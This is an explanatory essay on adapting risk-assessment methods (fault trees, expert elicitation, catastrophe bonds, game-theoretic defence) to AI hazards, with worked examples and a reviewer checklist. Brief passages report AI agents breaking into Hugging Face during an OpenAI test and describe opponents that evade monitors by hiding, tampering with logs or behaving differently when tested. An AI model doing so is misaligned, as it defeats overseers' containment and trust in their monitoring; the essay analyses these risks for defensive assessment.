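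The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. US power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt by then was about 2%. If the true rate was four times as high, the chance was 8%, and if it was 50 times as high, 63%. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but one accident was not enough to tell by how much. The accident also did not test the study's estimates of deaths, because little radioactive material escaped.

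The Lewis group had found the understated uncertainty without waiting for an accident, by reading the calculations and asking what evidence supported them. Reviewers of AI risk models can do the same.

### Testing AI risk models

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues concluded after their workshop with 22 experts that AI risk modelling has no such check. The catastrophes that the AI models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. By their account, no one has yet compared an estimate of catastrophic AI risk with later events.

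SaferAI's ransomware estimate would be one of the easier ones to test, because ransomware attacks are common. But SaferAI published it in December 2025, so there isn't yet a full year of results. Its range for the annual loss is also so wide that almost any plausible outcome would fit. The researchers compared only a baseline without AI with known past ransom payments. Forecasts of rare chatbot outputs and of AI progress have actually been tested, but they don't estimate harm.

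The workshop participants did not agree on what should replace a full test. One of their suggestions is to test part of a model in a controlled trial. Suppose a modeller assumes that an AI system doubles novices' chance of completing one step of an attack, from 10% to 20%. Researchers can give the system to half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' results, as developers already do in some "uplift studies". They should record the modeller's estimate before they see the data. If 40% of the volunteers with AI succeed, the modeller has to change the 20% estimate, even though the trial does not measure how many criminals would attempt an attack.

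Participants also proposed measures of a model's internal quality. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. Another method uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples the damage from each, so the total loss rises from 1 unit to 6. The extra attacks account for 1 of the 5 added units if the modeller adds them first, and 3 if the modeller adds them second. Their Shapley value is the average, 2, and the increase in damage per attack accounts for the other 3. If damage per attack remains the more important factor when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least stable.

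A model can give stable results and still be wrong. The Japanese mapmakers could have varied every number in their model, but as long as they assumed that the fault segments broke separately, no result would have included a magnitude 9 earthquake. A reviewer therefore has to vary a model's structure as well as its inputs.

An assessment can be checked only if its assumptions are written down. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current AI assessments often leave them out, so outsiders can't verify what a safety claim covers. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a register that links each number in a risk model to its assumptions, its evidence and the modeller's confidence in it. Reports of new attacks, incident databases and logs of how people use an AI model would show which assumptions no longer hold. The participants did not settle how often to update a risk model, but most thought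 that new evidence should trigger a revision regardless of the schedule.

Even a careful modeller will probably be overconfident. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that in many fields 20–45% of results fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them. If an AI risk estimate comes with a narrow range and no history of tested predictions, a reviewer should assume the true range is wider.

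### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can't confirm that an estimate of 0.1 accidents a year is right, but can find out whether the company would notice if it was wrong. For the company with the AI agent, the reviewer should check five things:

1. **Recorded predictions.** The company should give someone outside a dated list of predictions, each with a period, a probability and a source of data. "The agent will remain safe" is untestable. "The containment log will show no more than three failures in 2027, with 98% probability" is a prediction that can fail.
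2. **Stated assumptions.** Each number needs its evidence and the conditions under which it holds. If the company measured the monitor's 10% miss rate on ordinary attempts, the register should say so.
3. **Sensitivity to each assumption.** Suppose the company will tolerate 0.2 accidents a year. A miss rate above 20% would break that limit, so the monitor deserves more testing than an input that could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the decision.
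4. **Triggers for revision.** Whatever reopens the list of hazards, such as a new tool, should reopen the assessment too, and so should a fourth containment failure in a year. The company should also decide beforehand who has to revise it and which of the agent's permissions to suspend in the meantime.
5. **Independence from the developer.** Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that developers could produce the first risk model, but that outsiders should be able to challenge it with their own information. They also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer that buys its other services. Confidential details could go to a few trusted bodies, with legal protection for developers that disclose a risk before they have fixed it. The Lewis group began work nearly two years after the Reactor Safety Study came out, and only because politicians had complained. An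 AI developer should commission its review before release and agree in advance to publish the conclusions.

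## Where physical and digital hazards differ

Scientists and engineers developed most risk methods for rivers, geological faults and reactors. AI differs from these in five ways: attackers respond to defences, people choose whether to create the hazard, copies of a model share its flaws, distance offers little protection, and nobody knows how large the worst event could be. A method that ignores these differences may be unsuitable for AI, and even an independent reviewer can approve the result if the calculation is correct. Some physical hazards share a few of these features, so an assessor can sometimes borrow a method along with the changes that others made to handle them.

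### Attackers choose their targets

An earthquake does not look for the weakest building, but an attacker does, so strengthening one target can send the attack to another. Suppose a company expects one attack a year, on either its customer database or its payment system. (All the numbers are invented.) A successful attack costs €8 million at the database and €4 million at the payment system. Attackers have a 50% chance of success against an undefended target, and each engineer who works on its defence lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. The company has eight engineers, and three-quarters of past attacks were on the database. The table gives the average loss in millions of euros:

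| Engineers at database / payment system | If attackers choose the database | If attackers choose the payment system | Forecast from past attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 / 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 / 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

If attacks came at random, like storms, the company should assign all eight engineers to the database, with a forecast average loss of €1.1 million. But attackers who can see the defences and want to do the most damage will target the payment system, and the average loss will be €2 million. With six engineers at the database and two at the payment system, the loss is €1.6 million wherever they attack.

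The game-theoretic repair is to predict the attackers' best response to each possible defence, and then choose the defence whose best response does the least damage. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox recommended "two-level" models of this kind, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. He wanted an alternative to the formula behind several US methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect from terrorists:

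risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) extends the criticism to probabilistic risk assessment as a whole.

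Brown and Cox point out that the formula leaves out correlations between its three factors, and that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a warehouse is unguarded every second week. Attackers strike in 2% of the unguarded weeks and always succeed. In guarded weeks an attack would fail, so nobody tries. The average threat is 1% a week and the average vulnerability is 50%, so the formula gives a 0.5% chance of a successful attack each week, but the true chance is 1%. At a second warehouse, the threat is always 1.2% and the vulnerability is always 50%, so the formula correctly gives 0.6%. The formula therefore ranks the second warehouse as more dangerous, although a successful attack is more likely at the first.

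Attackers may also read the assessment. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attackers avoid the top two because they expect defences there, and the bottom two because those look too difficult, so they choose the third. Any published ranking will then be wrong, however skilled the experts are.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Ordinary PRA predicts plan B and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work. They use B if it will, and otherwise try A. The average number of deaths is then:

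- **Protecting only against B:** 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
- **Protecting against both:** (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000

A defender often doesn't know how much the attackers can find out. Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities that fits the known facts and choosing the protection with the smallest worst-case loss. In this example, that means protecting against both plans.

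They also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when attackers can investigate both plans, because attackers then abandon attempts that would fail. By their own numbers, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. If AI helps criminals test their plans in advance, a company could therefore see fewer attempts but suffer more harm.

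### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths it expected terrorists to cause with them. It used an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the production of the agent and possible interception. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, whether the outcome depended on luck or on a terrorist's decision.

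The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) objected to these fixed probabilities. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the tree would still give terrorists the same chance of choosing it. The report argued that analysts should calculate the probabilities of terrorists' decisions from their aims and the defences they could see. It also predicted that any attack would change every probability in the tree, making the assessment out of date just when officials needed it.

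In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) wrote that its experts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated probabilities. It objected that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists know which choices will kill the most people, which even the US government, with its advanced models, could not always predict. DHS argued that a decision model should use the consequences terrorists expect, but it had no data on these. It also had outside specialists poll other risk experts, and reported that the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism was at least open to debate.

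DHS was defending its own work, but its objection to assuming an all-knowing terrorist is strong. That objection doesn't justify the fixed probabilities, however, because a terrorist with mistaken beliefs can still react to a new defence. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, later compared PRA with a model in which the defender acts, the attacker responds and the defender responds in turn. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, he says that treating attackers' decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

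Analysts still use the old formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a list of what to consider. *Danger Zone*, a Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the field still defines terrorism risk as a function of these three factors.

The dispute applies to AI agents as well as people who misuse AI. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can itself discover and exploit new ways to fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, existing cyber-risk frameworks were built around human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't cover AI systems that act by themselves.

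Calculating an agent's best response is difficult because the analyst has to model what the agent believes, as DHS argued about terrorists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so an analyst who assumed they understood it would have wrongly predicted that they would stop once they had the answer. When analysts can't model an agent's beliefs, engineers can instead run a worst-case test of the containment.

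Opponents also make monitoring less reliable, because they can hide, tamper with logs or behave differently when they recognise a test. They make sharing information riskier too. Wei and Heim consider sharing information about safety hazards critical for learning, but note that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks. A company can reduce those risks by first telling only the people who must fix the vulnerability, and publishing later.

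River flooding poses a milder form of this problem. A levee on one bank can push the flood onto the other, but a hydrologist can use the shape of the valley to calculate where the water will go.

### People can decide not to create the hazard

A developer can decide not to train or release a model, whereas a town can't prevent a storm. This makes AI risk easier to reduce, but it also makes estimates of the risk harder to check. Suppose an assessor estimates that a model has a 40% chance of causing a serious accident within a year if anyone can use it, and a 5% chance if only vetted customers can (invented figures). The developer restricts access and no accident happens. That outcome is evidence only about the 5% estimate, so it doesn't support critics who might call the 40% estimate alarmist.

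Seismologists face the same difficulty with earthquakes that people cause. In Oklahoma, oil and gas companies pumped wastewater deep underground, and the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from about two a year before 2009 to about 900 in 2015. The earlier record was a poor guide to the new rate, which depended on how much water the companies pumped. The US Geological Survey responded by issuing one-year forecasts. Earthquakes became less frequent after regulators restricted the pumping and low oil prices reduced production.

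In 2006, engineers in Basel, Switzerland, pumped water into hot rock for a geothermal power project. They had planned to stop if the tremors became too strong, and they did, but the strongest tremor, of magnitude 3.4, came a few hours later. The authorities later ended the project based on a risk study, so nobody will find out whether the study's forecast of further earthquakes was right.

Dam owners can similarly keep a reservoir low until they have repaired a weak dam, which reduces both the chance of failure and the amount of water that would escape. A failure rate for the dam would therefore be misleading unless the engineer also gave the water level.

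For AI, the solution is to give a separate risk estimate for each decision the developer might take, and later check only the estimate for the decision it took. Fault trees and expert elicitation need little other change. Methods that rely on past frequencies are affected more, because those frequencies reflect earlier decisions about access and safeguards as well as the model's behaviour, so the developer is partly responsible for the loss of stationarity.

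A developer also can't always remove the hazard. As at Basel, the developer may stop too late, for instance after people have downloaded the model and can run it on their own computers. Another developer may also build something similar. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues warned that openly available models were only slightly behind closed ones, so dangerous capabilities could spread before adequate safeguards existed. If one developer holds back, the assessor should estimate how long that will delay the hazard instead of assuming that it has gone.

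### Copies of one model can fail together

A shared AI model could fail at thousands of organisations on the same day, whereas a shared settings file could disable two safeguards at one company. Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs €1 million (invented figures). In one case, their systems are all different and fail independently. In the other, they all use the same model and fail together:

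| | Independent systems | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | €1 million | €1 million |
| Loss that 99% of years do not exceed | €4 million | €0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | €4.4 million | €100 million |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The average loss is the same in both cases, so multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability would show no difference between them. The second row, called "value at risk" in finance, makes the copies look safer. Only the third row, the "expected shortfall", shows the danger. Perrier explains that critics fault value at risk for leaving out losses beyond the chosen percentage, and proposes using both measures for AI.

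Perrier also suggests modelling the connection between failures with a copula, a formula that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The assessor can estimate how often each system fails and then choose how strongly the failures are linked. The type of copula matters most for extreme losses. Under the common Gaussian copula, extreme failures in two systems become almost independent unless the systems are perfectly correlated, whereas a t-copula keeps them linked. Data on ordinary failures may not be enough to determine which copula is right.

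A hurricane or earthquake can damage every insured house in a region, so insurers limit how many policies they sell in one area, spread their business across several regions and pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. For AI, an insurer would have to limit how many of its customers depend on the same model. Customers who use models from different developers may still share a weakness if the developers used similar data and training methods.

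Catastrophe bonds cover some physical catastrophes that are too large even for reinsurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes adapting these bonds to AI. Investors would deposit money, and an AI developer would pay them a return each year. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their deposit, which would pay for the damage. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less.

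Reti and Weil assume that the investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, because nobody has the loss record to calculate the figure. They also assume that the investors would demand a return of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could then buy $350–500 million of cover. That is at most half the $1 billion in property damage at which an event can count as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

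An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds could lose money on both the bonds and their shares. Hurricanes have little effect on the wider market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. AI catastrophe bonds may work for moderate disasters, but Reti and Weil leave the hardest question, what event should trigger payment, to experiment. A court ruling is accurate but slow, while a measurable event allows fast payment but may be a poor sign of actual harm. Reti runs a company that quantifies AI risk, so he has an interest in this market.

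Shared faults also weaken the evidence from records, because a year without incidents across a thousand copies of a model does not amount to a thousand independent years of evidence. But tests on one copy apply to the others if their tools and settings are the same, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct every copy at once. An engineer, by contrast, has to inspect and reinforce old brick houses one by one.

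### Distance gives little protection

Earthquake shaking weakens as it spreads, so a map can show which towns are safer. Distance also gives people time to act. The time available is roughly the distance divided by the speed, less the time it takes to detect the event and send a warning:

| What is travelling | Distance | Approximate speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wave in a river | 100 km | 7 km/h | 14 hours |
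| Tsunami in deep ocean | 5,000 km | 700 km/h | 7 hours |
| Strong earthquake shaking | 100 km | 3.5 km/s | 29 seconds |
| Data in an optical cable | 10,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 0.05 seconds |

A digital attack does not weaken with distance, and it arrives long before anyone could issue a warning. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after about 80 minutes, but computers had already crashed on several continents.

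Earthquakes leave almost as little time to respond as AI incidents do, so seismologists rely on automatic responses. In Japan, an earthquake alert can trigger the brakes on high-speed trains before the strong shaking arrives. An AI company can similarly let its monitoring system cut off an agent's network access without waiting for a manager. Automatic responses to false alarms cause harm of their own, so they suit actions that are easy to reverse.

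Defenders can also get more warning than the travel time of data suggests, because an attacker usually has to find a target, break in and gain wider permissions before doing serious damage. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. For many AI hazards, defenders have to gain time by detecting these early steps. That time may shrink if AI systems complete the steps faster, but misuse that requires physical work, such as producing a weapon, will still take longer.

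The assessor also needs a map of how AI systems are connected, which may have little to do with where they are used. Two hospitals on the same street may use unrelated AI systems, while hospitals in Lisbon and Seoul may depend on the same model, login service and supplier. The map should also show barriers between systems, such as a network with no link to the internet. It would go out of date whenever somebody connected a new tool.

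Geography matters again once a digital failure has physical effects. If an attack cuts off a region's electricity, the authorities need an ordinary map of its hospitals, generators and roads. But they may not be able to borrow repair crews from other regions, as flooded towns do, if those regions have the same failure. Pandemics and large solar storms can also strike many countries at about the same time, so emergency planners already have some experience of disasters that leave no unaffected neighbours to help.

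### The size of the worst event is unknown

Engineers can estimate how large an earthquake or flood could be from the length of a fault, the moisture that air can hold and the traces of ancient disasters, though they sometimes get it wrong, as they did in Japan. There is no comparable theory or record for AI accidents.

How much this matters depends on how quickly events become rarer as they grow. Suppose losses of at least €1 million occur once a year on average, and the number of events per year with a loss of at least *x* million euros is:

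N(x) = x^(−α)

A smaller α means that large events are more common. The table shows the average yearly loss if no event can exceed €1 billion, and if the limit is €1 trillion instead (invented figures):

| When losses are ten times larger, events are | Limit of €1 billion | Limit of €1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer (α = 2) | €2 million | €2 million |
| 10 times rarer (α = 1) | €7 million | €14 million |
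| About 3 times rarer (α = 0.5) | €31 million | €1 billion |

The assumed limit barely affects the result in the first row but determines almost all of it in the last, where the average would be infinite without a limit. An assessor may not be able to tell from a short record which row applies. Even with α = 0.5, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no loss of €100 million or more in ten years.

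Perrier's model of extreme AI failures uses a generalised Pareto distribution with no upper limit. Experts would choose its shape parameter, ξ (which corresponds to 1/α), and their choice would determine most of the average loss. Expected losses, limits on deaths and the cost-loss rule for warnings all become unreliable if they depend on the tail of this distribution.

Assessors of physical hazards also struggle to judge how bad an event could be when they extrapolate beyond their records, though the problem is milder for them. Engineers deal with it by designing for a chosen worst case, but an AI assessor has little basis for choosing one. It is more dependable to limit the possible damage, for example by capping an agent's spending or putting a physical barrier between the agent and a power station's controls. A catastrophe bond caps only the investors' losses. Victims would have to bear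 any damage above the bond's amount or seek compensation from the developer.

### New methods or adapted ones?

Brown and Cox make the clearest case for new methods. They consider ordinary probabilistic risk assessment appropriate for earthquakes and tornadoes but generally unjustified for attackers who can investigate their options. In their examples, even perfectly calibrated experts may recommend the wrong defence, so inaccurate probabilities are not their main concern. Wisakanto and colleagues also describe AI as a fundamentally different class of hazard that traditional probabilistic methods cannot handle alone.

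The argument for adapting the old methods is that they are still largely useful. Some of the experts consulted for DHS thought that an analysis of terrorism without probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have serious shortcomings. Jackson and colleagues call classical PRA a poor fit for AI "without significant adaptation", and expect a useful approach to combine several research traditions. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt PRA for AI. The National Academies found the same combination of difficulties, scarce direct evidence and adaptive adversaries, in assessments of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

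The two positions are closer than they seem, because Brown and Cox accept decision trees, which engineers can combine with ordinary event trees. For the company with eight engineers, the analyst needs a new way to predict where attackers will go but can still use a fault tree to estimate whether they will succeed. When copies of a model fail together, existing insurance tools are enough if the assessor knows who uses which model. However, neither a new method nor an adapted one can supply the evidence needed to set the missing maximum.

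The ratings in the table are judgements. "Severe" means the usual form of the method can lead to the wrong decision, "moderate" means the method needs extra information or calculations, and "slight" means it works much as before.

| Method | Attackers choose | People create the hazard | Copies fail together | Distance doesn't protect | No known maximum | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
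| Hazard, exposure and vulnerability | Severe | Moderate | Moderate | Severe | Severe | Map connections and cap losses |
| Hazard-finding methods | Moderate | Slight | Slight | Slight | Slight | Ask what an attacker would try |
| Fault and event trees | Severe | Moderate | Moderate | Slight | Moderate | Model attackers' choices as decisions |
| Frequencies from records | Severe | Severe | Severe | Slight | Severe | Keep separate records and don't count copies as independent |
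| Expert elicitation | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Slight | Severe | Ask for an estimate under each decision |
| Monitoring | Severe | Slight | Slight | Moderate | Slight | Look for the early steps of an attack |
| Limits and warnings | Moderate | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Severe | Automate the first response and set fixed limits |
| Checking forecasts | Moderate | Severe | Severe | Slight | Severe | Check only the estimate for the decision taken |
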